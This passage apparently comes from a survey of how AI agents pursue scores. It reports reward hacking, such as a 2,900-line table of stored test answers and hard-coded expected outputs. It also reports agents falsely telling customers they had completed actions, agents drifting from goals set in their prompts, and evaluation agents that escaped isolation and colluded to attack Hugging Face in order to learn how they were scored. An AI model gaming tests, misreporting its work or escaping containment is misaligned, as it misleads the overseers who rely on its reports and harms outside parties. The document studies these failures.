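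A visible leaderboard can also lead every agent to copy the leader. The Station therefore hides other agents' submissions from agents younger than 50 ticks, but lets them read the records of their own lineage. It also has a Stagnation Protocol. If the top score hasn't improved for a set period, such as 100 ticks, the run continues, but all agents receive a message asking them to reread the archive, abandon the leading method and start again from something simpler.

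The protocol led to the best method on a task about RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells. At tick 477, after more than 100 ticks without progress, an agent called Veritas III responded to the message by devising a new way to represent positions in an RNA sequence, using the letters around each position. Its method scored below the leader, but Veritas III published a paper about it. Another agent, Quaero I, built the idea into the method that took the lead at tick 577. A search that kept only the highest-scoring programs might have discarded the idea.

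### The Station's scores

Chung and Du tested the Station on five tasks. Two were different sizes of the packing problem. Another was batch integration, which means merging measurements of gene activity in single cells from different experiments without erasing real biological differences. The other two were ZAPBench, a benchmark for predicting activity across the brain of a larval zebrafish, and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

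| Task | Measure | Station | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 32 circles | sum of radii | 2.93957 | 2.93794 (AlphaEvolve) |
| Circle packing, 26 circles | sum of radii | 2.63598 | 2.63586 (AlphaEvolve) |
| Batch integration | average of 13 metrics | 0.5877 | 0.5867 (LLM-Tree-Search) |
| ZAPBench | mean error, lower is better | 0.02637 | 0.02662 (LLM-Tree-Search) |
| RNA modelling | average over seven datasets | 66.3% | 63.4% (Lyra) |
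| Sokoban | puzzles solved | 94.9% | 91.1% (DRC) |

The packing records are tiny improvements, about 0.06% for 32 circles and 0.005% for 26, but they are real because anyone can check a packing exactly. The batch-integration result is harder to interpret. The Station's method beat LLM-Tree-Search, a search system from Google, on two mouse datasets (0.645 against 0.613) but lost on four human ones (0.559 against 0.574), so its overall lead of 0.001 depends on which datasets the benchmark includes. It is more impressive that the Station used fewer than 5,000 evaluations, while LLM-Tree-Search used roughly 130,000 to 260,000.

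The gains on RNA and Sokoban are much larger than the reported margins of error. The Sokoban figure may be slightly inflated, because agents were trying to raise the solve rate on the test puzzles during the run. For RNA, ZAPBench and batch integration, Chung and Du kept the test data from the agents. DRC was the best earlier method only among those that don't plan with a model of the game. Thinker, which does, had already solved 94.5% of the puzzles, but it needed about five days of training, compared with 45 minutes for the Station's method.

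A 2026 follow-up applied the Station to pure mathematics, with 12 construction problems from the AlphaEvolve catalogue and two further case studies. A construction problem asks for an object, such as a packing, that a program can check. The agents obtained results new to the literature on five problems, and also produced theorems and analyses explaining how their constructions work. Although the environment had an exact score, its designers gave the agents an occasional "holiday" from their work, with random prompts meant to encourage open-ended thought.

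One of the five problems was the kissing number in dimension 11. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In three dimensions it is 12, but in most higher dimensions mathematicians know only upper and lower limits. The Station's agents found new arrangements of 604 spheres.

EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents share and discuss solutions, shows how a verifier helps agents work together on a problem. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes how agents first found an arrangement of 594 spheres that was almost valid numerically. The platform's verifier could certify only an exact arrangement, so they converted the approximate coordinates into an exact structure. How to interpret numerical arrangements as geometric objects made up 34% of their discussion. Later agents didn't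 have to trust whoever had found the arrangement, because the verifier had confirmed it was correct. They started from it, searched a larger family of algebraic structures, and found an arrangement of 604 spheres.

### Fixing the evaluator while the strategy learns

In the Station, agents change their methods by reading and thinking, but the weights of the underlying models stay the same. *MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains a team of agents during the search. A Coordinator looks at the tree of programs so far, chooses which to develop and writes a research direction for each. Scientists turn these directions into hypotheses and plans. An Executor, whose weights never change, carries out the plans, and a fixed evaluator scores each result. MELD then converts the score to a scale from 0 to 1.

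The team's aim is the best single program it can find within its budget, which makes it difficult to reward individual rounds. If a program earned a reward for beating its predecessor, the team could collect rewards on branches that remain far behind the leader. If only new records counted, most rounds would earn nothing. Tang and colleagues use a smoothed version of the maximum:

Φ = τ ln[(1 / (K + 1)) Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ)]

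K is the number of evaluations in the budget. The sum covers K + 1 slots, one for the starting program and one for each evaluation. The score in slot i is sᵢ, which is 0 if the attempt failed or hasn't happened yet. The temperature τ determines how closely Φ follows the best score. A round's reward is how much it raises Φ.

Suppose the budget allows three evaluations, τ is 0.1, and the starting program scores 0.5. A new program that scores 0.6 raises Φ from 0.363 to 0.493, so the reward is 0.130. A program that scores 0.4 still earns the team 0.030, although it is slightly worse than the starting program, while one that scores 0.1 earns only 0.001.

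To learn from these rewards, MELD runs several versions of a round from the same starting point and compares each version's reward with the average of the others, similar to the group comparison in GRPO. It alternates between updating the Coordinator and updating the Scientists. They share a small, 4-billion-parameter model, but each has its own set of added weights, so the Scientists can specialise in different kinds of research.

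MELD had the best average score on 20 of 22 machine-learning tasks from two benchmarks, MLGym and MLE-bench. Its aggregate score on MLGym was 0.748, compared with 0.684 for a version of ARTS, a system that trains a single Scientist. MELD used a small model as its Scientist, while most of the other systems used proprietary models. All of the systems used the same Executor, so the small model didn't have to implement its plans alone. Tang and colleagues describe the process as recursive self-improvement, but its scope is narrow because the added weights reset at the start of each task and nothing the agents learn can change what counts as a good result.

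A fixed criterion keeps agents on task only if they can't edit the evaluator, because editing it would be an easier way to raise their score than doing the task. *CORAL* (Qu et al., 2026) lets long-running agents share a persistent memory but gives them isolated workspaces and keeps the evaluator separate.

### How much of the success is due to the score?

These results show which ways of using a score work better, but not how much the score itself contributed. MELD and its rivals worked towards the same evaluators, and AlphaEvolve and LLM-Tree-Search also had scores to guide them. *AutoScientists* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports seven accepted improvements by a team of agents where a single-agent approach found none, which is evidence for teams, but accepting an improvement already requires a criterion.

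A direct test would give the same agents the same task and tools, and vary only whether they receive a score. Chung and Du came closest when they ran a Station without any objective, where the agents came to believe that the Station was alive. But they also used a different mix of models, removed the research task and switched off the reviewer, so the missing score can't explain the result by itself. In later work on unscored research, they suggest that agents studying memory in neural networks often turned to improving memory performance because it had a clear metric. If so, agents can be drawn to a metric even when nobody has made it the goal.

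### A goal stated only in the prompt

A developer could give the agent a goal without using an evaluator. The agent would then have to keep pursuing that goal as other text accumulates, including arguments for doing something else. A customer support agent faces this all day because many customers ask for exceptions to company policy.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well agents keep to such a goal. Each agent managed a portfolio at a fictional firm, Apex Capital, and was given a goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. The goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new stock prices and used tools to buy and sell. One group of stocks suited the agent's goal and another suited the opposite goal, so its trades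 showed which goal it was following.

In the first main experiment, Arike and colleagues put the agents under pressure for 30 quarters. The agents received news articles about competitors succeeding with the opposite strategy, emails from employees and investors complaining about the fund's direction, and unrelated technical questions as distractions. Once an agent began to drift, it also received articles praising its new strategy. None of these messages directly told an agent to change its goal.

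Each run under pressure had a matching baseline run without it. The drift score compares the two:

drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_pressure)

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks suited to its original goal. If an agent invested 80% of its budget this way in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift would be 0.2. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs. Because the formula counts only drift away from the goal, random variation alone would produce a small positive average, so very low scores are weak evidence of drift.

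When the system prompt simply stated the goal, the four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A score of 0.93 means the agent put, on average, at most 7% of its budget into the stocks that suited its goal.

Arike and colleagues made the prompt firmer by adding a reminder that profit was the agent's "one and only goal", with instructions to spend the whole budget on it and ignore emissions completely. They made a similar addition to the emissions version. These additions significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals, and the relative reduction was larger for the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

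Not all the drift with the weaker prompt was clearly a failure. An employee who kept getting emails from investors asking for lower emissions might reasonably conclude that the firm's priorities had changed. The firmer prompt removed that ambiguity, which may explain part of its effect. A score based on a fixed rule has the same advantage, because emails cannot change how the evaluator calculates it.

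A second set of experiments tested whether agents would return to their original goal after pursuing another one. For example, an agent with the emissions goal first had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, and then switch to cutting emissions. By the time of the switch, more than 95% of its portfolio was in profitable but polluting stocks. The prompt had told it to sell these in the second phase, but the agent had to check the fund's size to know when that phase began.

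Here an agent could drift by doing nothing, so Arike and colleagues added a second measure: the share of unsuitable stocks in the agent's final portfolio minus the share in the baseline's. If the baseline ended with 5% in polluting stocks and the agent still held 45%, its drift through inaction would be 0.4.

All four models drifted more when the first phase lasted longer, but by very different amounts. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting. Further tests linked drift to a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context. A long record of profitable trades gives the model many examples of buying for profit, while the original goal may appear only once, at the beginning.

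These models date from 2024, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Arike and colleagues, argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goal. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models failed catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens.

Arike and colleagues used their drift scores only for analysis and never showed them to the agents, so the experiments don't measure how much a score would have helped. They do suggest that seeing relevant numbers isn't enough to prevent drift. The agents with the profit goal received new stock prices every quarter, yet they drifted more than those with the emissions goal. Nothing in the trading simulation rejected a purchase that went against the agent's goal. In AlphaEvolve, by contrast, the software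 uses the score to select which programs to develop further, regardless of what the model has read in the meantime.

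## How can agents meet a criterion without doing the task?

Selecting programs by score works well for circle packing because the score measures exactly what mathematicians want. Most criteria are proxies for the goal, so selecting by them also keeps work that scores well without achieving the goal.

### Tickets closed and problems solved

Suppose a company tries two policies for its support agent, each for a week. Under the careful policy, the agent investigates every complaint. It closes 20 tickets and solves 18 customers' problems. Under the hasty policy, it sends a reassuring reply and closes the ticket straight away. It closes 60 tickets and solves 5 problems.

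| Policy | Tickets closed (proxy) | Problems solved (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 18 |
| Hasty | 60 | 5 |

The true reward is the one the company would use if it could observe the outcome directly. In this example, it is one point for each solved problem. The hasty policy ranks first by the ticket counter but last by the true reward.

A learning algorithm that started from the careful policy could move gradually to the hasty one. If the agent works hastily for a share λ of its time, it closes 20 + 40λ tickets a week and solves 18 − 13λ problems. At λ = 0.5, it closes 40 tickets and solves 11.5 problems. The number of closed tickets rises at every step, so a manager who watches only that number sees steady improvement.

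This is reward hacking even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It differs from the mistake Park and Choi observed, in which an agent wrongly believes it has made progress, because here the score does go up.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a formal definition on reversals like this one. Take two reward functions and a set of policies, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under each reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

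J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The proxy may still give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the second choice leaves more rooms clean. Leaving things out of a reward can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on their combined value.

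The two-room proxy is safe only if the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean each room. Suppose one robot cleans the attic one day in ten, at random, and does nothing else, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, with average rewards of 0.1 and 0, but their true averages are 0.1 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They considered all stationary stochastic policies, which choose each action with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Over that set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if at least one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that simplifies the true reward in any useful way is therefore hackable.

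The proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear in visit counts:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy is expected to take action a in state s, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two rewards have the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. If the set includes every policy near some point, it includes the policy that such a step from that point reaches.

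The same result applies even if a designer considers only the policies that a good learning algorithm might end up with, because the policies whose proxy return is within a small margin of the best still fill a neighbourhood. It also applies to policies that are almost deterministic.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy does exist when the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The ticket example shows why the condition is needed. With only two policies, any proxy that distinguishes them must rank them correctly or backwards, so no useful proxy can be merely simpler than the true reward. The theorem doesn't give the designer a way to find such a proxy. It also suits a company choosing among a few finished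 agents better than it suits training, which adjusts the probabilities of actions continuously.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts two reward functions as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite order, even if no learning algorithm would ever find those policies. The theorem also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. They mention an earlier experiment in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

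*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to ordinary concerns. The definition starts from a base policy, such as the agent before training, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. If the support agent solved 18 problems before training and 5 afterwards, it has hacked the counter. If it solved only 3 before, the hasty policy is a small improvement and doesn't count as hacking, even though a much better policy was available.

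### How far can developers optimise a learned reward?

If nearly every proxy is hackable, developers need to know how far they can optimise a proxy before the true reward suffers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for reward models trained on preferences. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had really improved.

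They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives every answer the same probability as the original did, and grows as the two move apart. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

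R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy, including its size and training data. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. Picking the best of 6 answers then gives a gold score of about 0.74, and picking the best of 147 gives 1.00, the highest possible. Picking the best of 22,000 gives only 0.75, about the same as with 6, even though the proxy's own score would have kept rising.

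Noise in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. If an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus random error, the answer with the highest score probably has both high quality and a large positive error. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, true quality rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. This would slow the growth of the gold score but never reverse it. Because the gold scores fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that there was also another cause, such as errors that grow in the unusual answers that heavy optimisation leads to.

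Larger proxies and more training data helped. The usual protection, a penalty on KL divergence, did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence. It had an effect similar to stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

These models are now several generations old, but later studies have found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the decline in quality. Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback during training, which slows over-optimisation,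 but the gains shrink each time, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

The most useful recent result concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on how much any policy can improve:

Δ ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Δ is the gain in average gold reward over the original model, and σ is the spread of gold rewards among possible answers. K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit and only adds to the risk of over-optimisation.

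More data raises the limit on the gain slowly. The limit is about 3.7σ if 2pM is 1,000, and about 5.3σ with a thousand times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results.

The derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent and normally distributed, and the experiments used single replies to prompts. An agent that works for hours can affect what it sees later, so the same limits may not hold. Even so, a company with few human comparisons should optimise against them only lightly.

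Rubrics applied by a model judge have the same weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Hacking occurs when training raises the bias term, for instance through longer or more flattering answers, while true quality stays flat or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) reviews experiments in which models learned to meet a rubric's criteria as worded while the overall answer got worse. One response is to drop some criteria at random during training, so that the model does not keep optimising the same rubric. Another, used in *RubricArmor*, is to repair faults in the rubric before training.

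### Software that passes only the visible tests

The gap is easier to measure in coding agents, because researchers can hide some of the tests from them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) tested agents on 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions ranged from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for a simple data format, to about 110,000 lines, for an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required.

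Their measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

On a database task, for example, the visible tests covered three features separately: joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had introduced.

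Across about 2,000 runs, nearly all agents did well on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between visible and hidden scores. Gaps were larger on longer tasks. The 90th percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

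Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking. That is reasonable if the term covers any work that passes the tests without meeting the specification, but a positive gap doesn't show that an agent meant to cheat. When the team inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many more failures to connect features. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which also suggests that many of the agents couldn't build the whole system. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so the hidden pass rate matters more to a user.

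One of the rare deliberate cases closely matches the ticket example. An agent was asked to write a C compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software kept the table because it selected by score on the visible tests.

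More search gives an agent more chances to find shortcuts as well as real improvements. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score measured the speed of each program by itself, but the real aim was to train a whole neural network faster. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points.

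They also asked the agent to review its recent work for signs of hacking whenever its score improved. This lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems. Prompting the agent to reflect is therefore not a dependable defence, perhaps because the visible score still determines which version is kept.

### Can a model judge catch the cheating?

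Inspecting the code may reveal a hack that the tests miss. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested this with 154 hard programming problems. Agents could read and edit the test files, so they could easily copy the expected answers into their code or change the tests. The researchers secretly held back up to 10 test cases per problem, monitored the test files for edits, and asked model judges to classify the final code as legitimate, hacking, or a heuristic, meaning a shortcut that works on many cases without solving the problem in general.

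The best judges did very well on problems with clear tests. GPT-5 caught every known hack and raised one false alarm, classing a legitimate program as a heuristic. The hidden tests added little, since some heuristics passed them and some legitimate programs failed one because of an overlooked edge case. This result probably differs from *SpecBench*'s because these hidden tests were a random sample of the original tests, whereas those in *SpecBench* checked combinations that the visible ones left out.

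The evidence for the judges is thin, though. Only 12 of the 308 submissions in the comparison were hacks. People reviewed mainly the submissions that at least one detector had flagged, so any hack that every detector missed probably went uncounted. On a broader collection described by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of hacks.

Agents cheated far more often when the tests were faulty. On the 145 problems with clear tests, Codex hard-coded expected answers in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code in 2.1%. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem, the rates were 44.4% and 33.3%. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but there is a convincing explanation for the difference. When a test requires an arbitrary answer, an honest solution fails and cheating may be the only way to pass. The unintentional test errors found in many benchmarks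 can therefore encourage cheating as well as misjudge good work.

### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what an agent can do. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 by estimating its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

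The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The usual rule counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But this rule gives a model no credit for its ability when it cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success can credit a model with ability it lacks, and excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It judged from other evidence,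 including benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR notes that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompt and the wording of the task. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that this review didn't change its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents recognised that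 the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group find ways to cheat. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report.

### Would better tests solve the problem?

Developers can replace a poor criterion with a better one, but the better one can still reward the wrong policy. For the support agent, the company could subtract one point whenever a customer writes again about a closed ticket. The careful policy leaves 2 problems unsolved and the hasty policy leaves 55. If a share q of those customers write again, the scores are 20 − 2q and 60 − 55q. The careful policy scores higher only if q is above about 0.75, so the new criterion still ranks the policies wrongly if more than about a quarter of those customers give up. The agent could also raise its score by making it harder for customers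 to write back.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether better visible tests would help by adding ones that combined several features, while keeping the hidden tests the same. The gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Better tests seem to help most when the agent can do the work but could pass the original tests without doing it. If the agent can't build the whole system, additional tests give it more separate cases to patch.

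Even a thorough test suite can omit a whole type of requirement. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler then passed 83.3% of the 299 hidden tests in *SpecBench*. In nearly all its failures, it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The standard suite tested only valid programs. Half of the hidden tests came from that suite, so the 83.3% score probably overstates the compiler's correctness.

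The case for better tests is strongest where the existing ones are wrong. The *EvilGenie* results suggest that removing impossible tasks and arbitrary answers takes away a reason to cheat, and doing so doesn't require anyone to foresee every exploit. Stricter checking alone may redirect an agent's efforts toward deceiving the checker. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents believed that the scorer would examine how they had obtained their answers, and many worked on deceiving it.

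Developers can also separate the tests that agents optimise from those that decide whether to use the result. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. In the compiler run, a small set of hidden tests would have been enough to reject the table of stored answers and keep the real compiler. But if the search software had used those tests to choose among hundreds of versions, they would have become part of the target, and the developers would have needed new ones.

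## What happens when an agent judges its own progress?

For many jobs there is no test, and the easiest substitute is the agent's own opinion of its work. Park and Choi measured how useful that opinion is by giving one agent the same job under three different evaluators and comparing the results.

### One agent, three evaluators

The agent's goal was to get more visitors to sign up for a service on a small website. It could edit the landing page, the signup steps and the marketing text. Many different changes might help, and no test suite can identify in advance which ones will.

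A program simulated the visitors. After each change it measured four features of the site: whether the landing page had a clear call to action (such as a signup button), how large the page was, how many steps the signup took and how long the text was. A formula turned these features into a probability of signing up, which the program applied to a fixed group of visitors. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so the number of signups could change only if the site did.

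The agent had no network connection to the simulator. Before each run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string from the simulator's server, even with the exact address.

In each cycle, the agent made a change and explained it, and the evaluator accepted or rejected it. An accepted change went live. After a rejection, the software restored the last accepted version and gave the agent feedback for its next attempt. The three evaluators worked as follows:

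- The self-report evaluator accepted a change whenever the agent had edited the files and given a reason.
- The model judge, a stronger model than the agent, read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that attractive additions can make a page too heavy.
- The signup evaluator accepted a change only if the number of simulated signups rose.

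Self-report and the model judge are in-band evaluation, which relies on what the agent wrote or produced in its session. The model that decides when Claude Code has reached its goal is also in-band, since it reads only the conversation. The signup count is out-of-band because it comes from a separate source that the agent can't write to. A real company could use payment records or web analytics the same way.

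### The progress mirage

Park and Choi ran each evaluator three times, with six cycles per run, for 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. Park and Choi call this a "progress mirage", in which the agent's records show steady progress while the outcome stalls or gets worse. They measure it as the share of accepted changes that brought no gain.

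| Evaluator | Accepted changes without a gain | Real improvements rejected | Best signup count | Final signup count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Model judge | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The signup counts are averages over three runs, and the site started at 33.3 signups. Under self-report, the agent reached a good version of the site, then made further changes that reduced signups by 19%.

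In one run, the agent removed two unnecessary steps, and signups rose from 33 to 47. A new headline and a clear button brought them to 95, and dropping a verification step brought them to 104. The agent then added customer praise, an email box on the landing page and a named testimonial. All three are standard advice for such pages, and the agent claimed each would help, but signups fell to 91. Obvious changes worked while the site had large faults, but once the agent had fixed those, it could no longer tell which plausible changes would help.

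The signup evaluator's zeros follow from its rule, so they aren't a finding. The judge's errors are more informative. It accepted a redesigned top section with a list of benefits that reduced signups by 23 because it made the page heavier. It also rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16 signups, because it flagged possible broken links.

These percentages come from very few cases. In its 18 cycles, the judge accepted nine changes, four of which lowered signups, and rejected three of eight real improvements. A different verdict on one improvement would have moved the 38% figure by more than 12 points.

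### Was the judge weak or badly informed?

The judge may have reasoned poorly, or the files may have lacked the information it needed. Park and Choi tested this with a task whose success was visible in the files. The site had to have a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge now accepted every useful change and rejected every useless one. This fits the *EvilGenie* result that model judges detect cheating well when it is visible in the code. The self-report evaluator still accepted every change, half of which achieved nothing.

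So the judge could compare a page with a stated standard but couldn't reliably predict how visitors would respond to it. Park and Choi conclude that improving the judge isn't enough when the evidence of success isn't in what it reads. A judge with more experience of these visitors might make better predictions, but the signup evaluator measured the actual result.

The signup evaluator's feedback included the signup numbers, which might also have helped the agent think of better changes. Park and Choi therefore repeated the experiment, telling the agent only whether the evaluator had accepted its change. The final count averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers, and the ranges overlapped. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting harmful changes, although three runs of each version are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from the numbers.

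### How far can the pilot be trusted?

The work is a preliminary draft by two independent researchers, who tested one agent model and one judge. They wrote down their hypotheses beforehand but didn't finish the procedure for freezing the plan. Their main measure also differs from the one in the draft plan, which counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. All three evaluators would have scored zero under that definition, because every bad change they accepted on the signup task made things worse. The new definition makes more sense, and Park and Choi report both results.

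The simulated visitors are a bigger limitation, because their behaviour follows a fixed formula. If Park and Choi had given customer praise a positive effect, some of the agent's failures would have been successes. They reply that real websites behave similarly, citing reports that about two-thirds of the ideas experts favour fail to improve results in controlled trials. This makes the direction of the result believable, but the 44% figure still depends on the formula.

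The formula also rewarded at least one doubtful change, the removal of an email verification step. The judge rejected this change because it would let in unverified signups. The simulator recorded seven more signups, so the rejection counts as a mistake in the experiment, though many companies would agree with the judge. Out-of-band measures can be poor proxies too, as the ticket counter was for customer support.

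Real signups also arrive late and vary by chance. A rule that accepts a change only when signups rise would therefore accept some bad changes and reject some good ones, along with all maintenance work that leaves the count unchanged.

Park and Choi designed the experiment after observing a consumer web service that agents had run for six weeks. The agents approved all 57 cycles they evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed at zero or flat. Noticing the stagnation didn't help, because the agents also counted a new analysis of it as progress. Once an external evaluator tied approval to real outcomes, the agents switched from writing analyses to releasing changes in the next cycles. This is a single case without a control group, and Park and Choi present it only as motivation.

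### Agents that announce success

Much larger studies have compared what agents claim with what they did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 records of eight models on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani calls 616 of those failures (36%) false successes because the agent told the customer that it had completed the action, for example that it had processed a refund when the database had no record of one.

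The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This may explain the lower rate, but telecom was the only setting where the customer could do so, and it may differ in other ways.

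Advani also studied coding agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving email, shopping and other personal apps. The agents recorded in a database whether they thought they had succeeded. They claimed success in 76% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had a recorded verdict. The models were older, and the figure excludes agents that gave no verdict and designs that always reported success.

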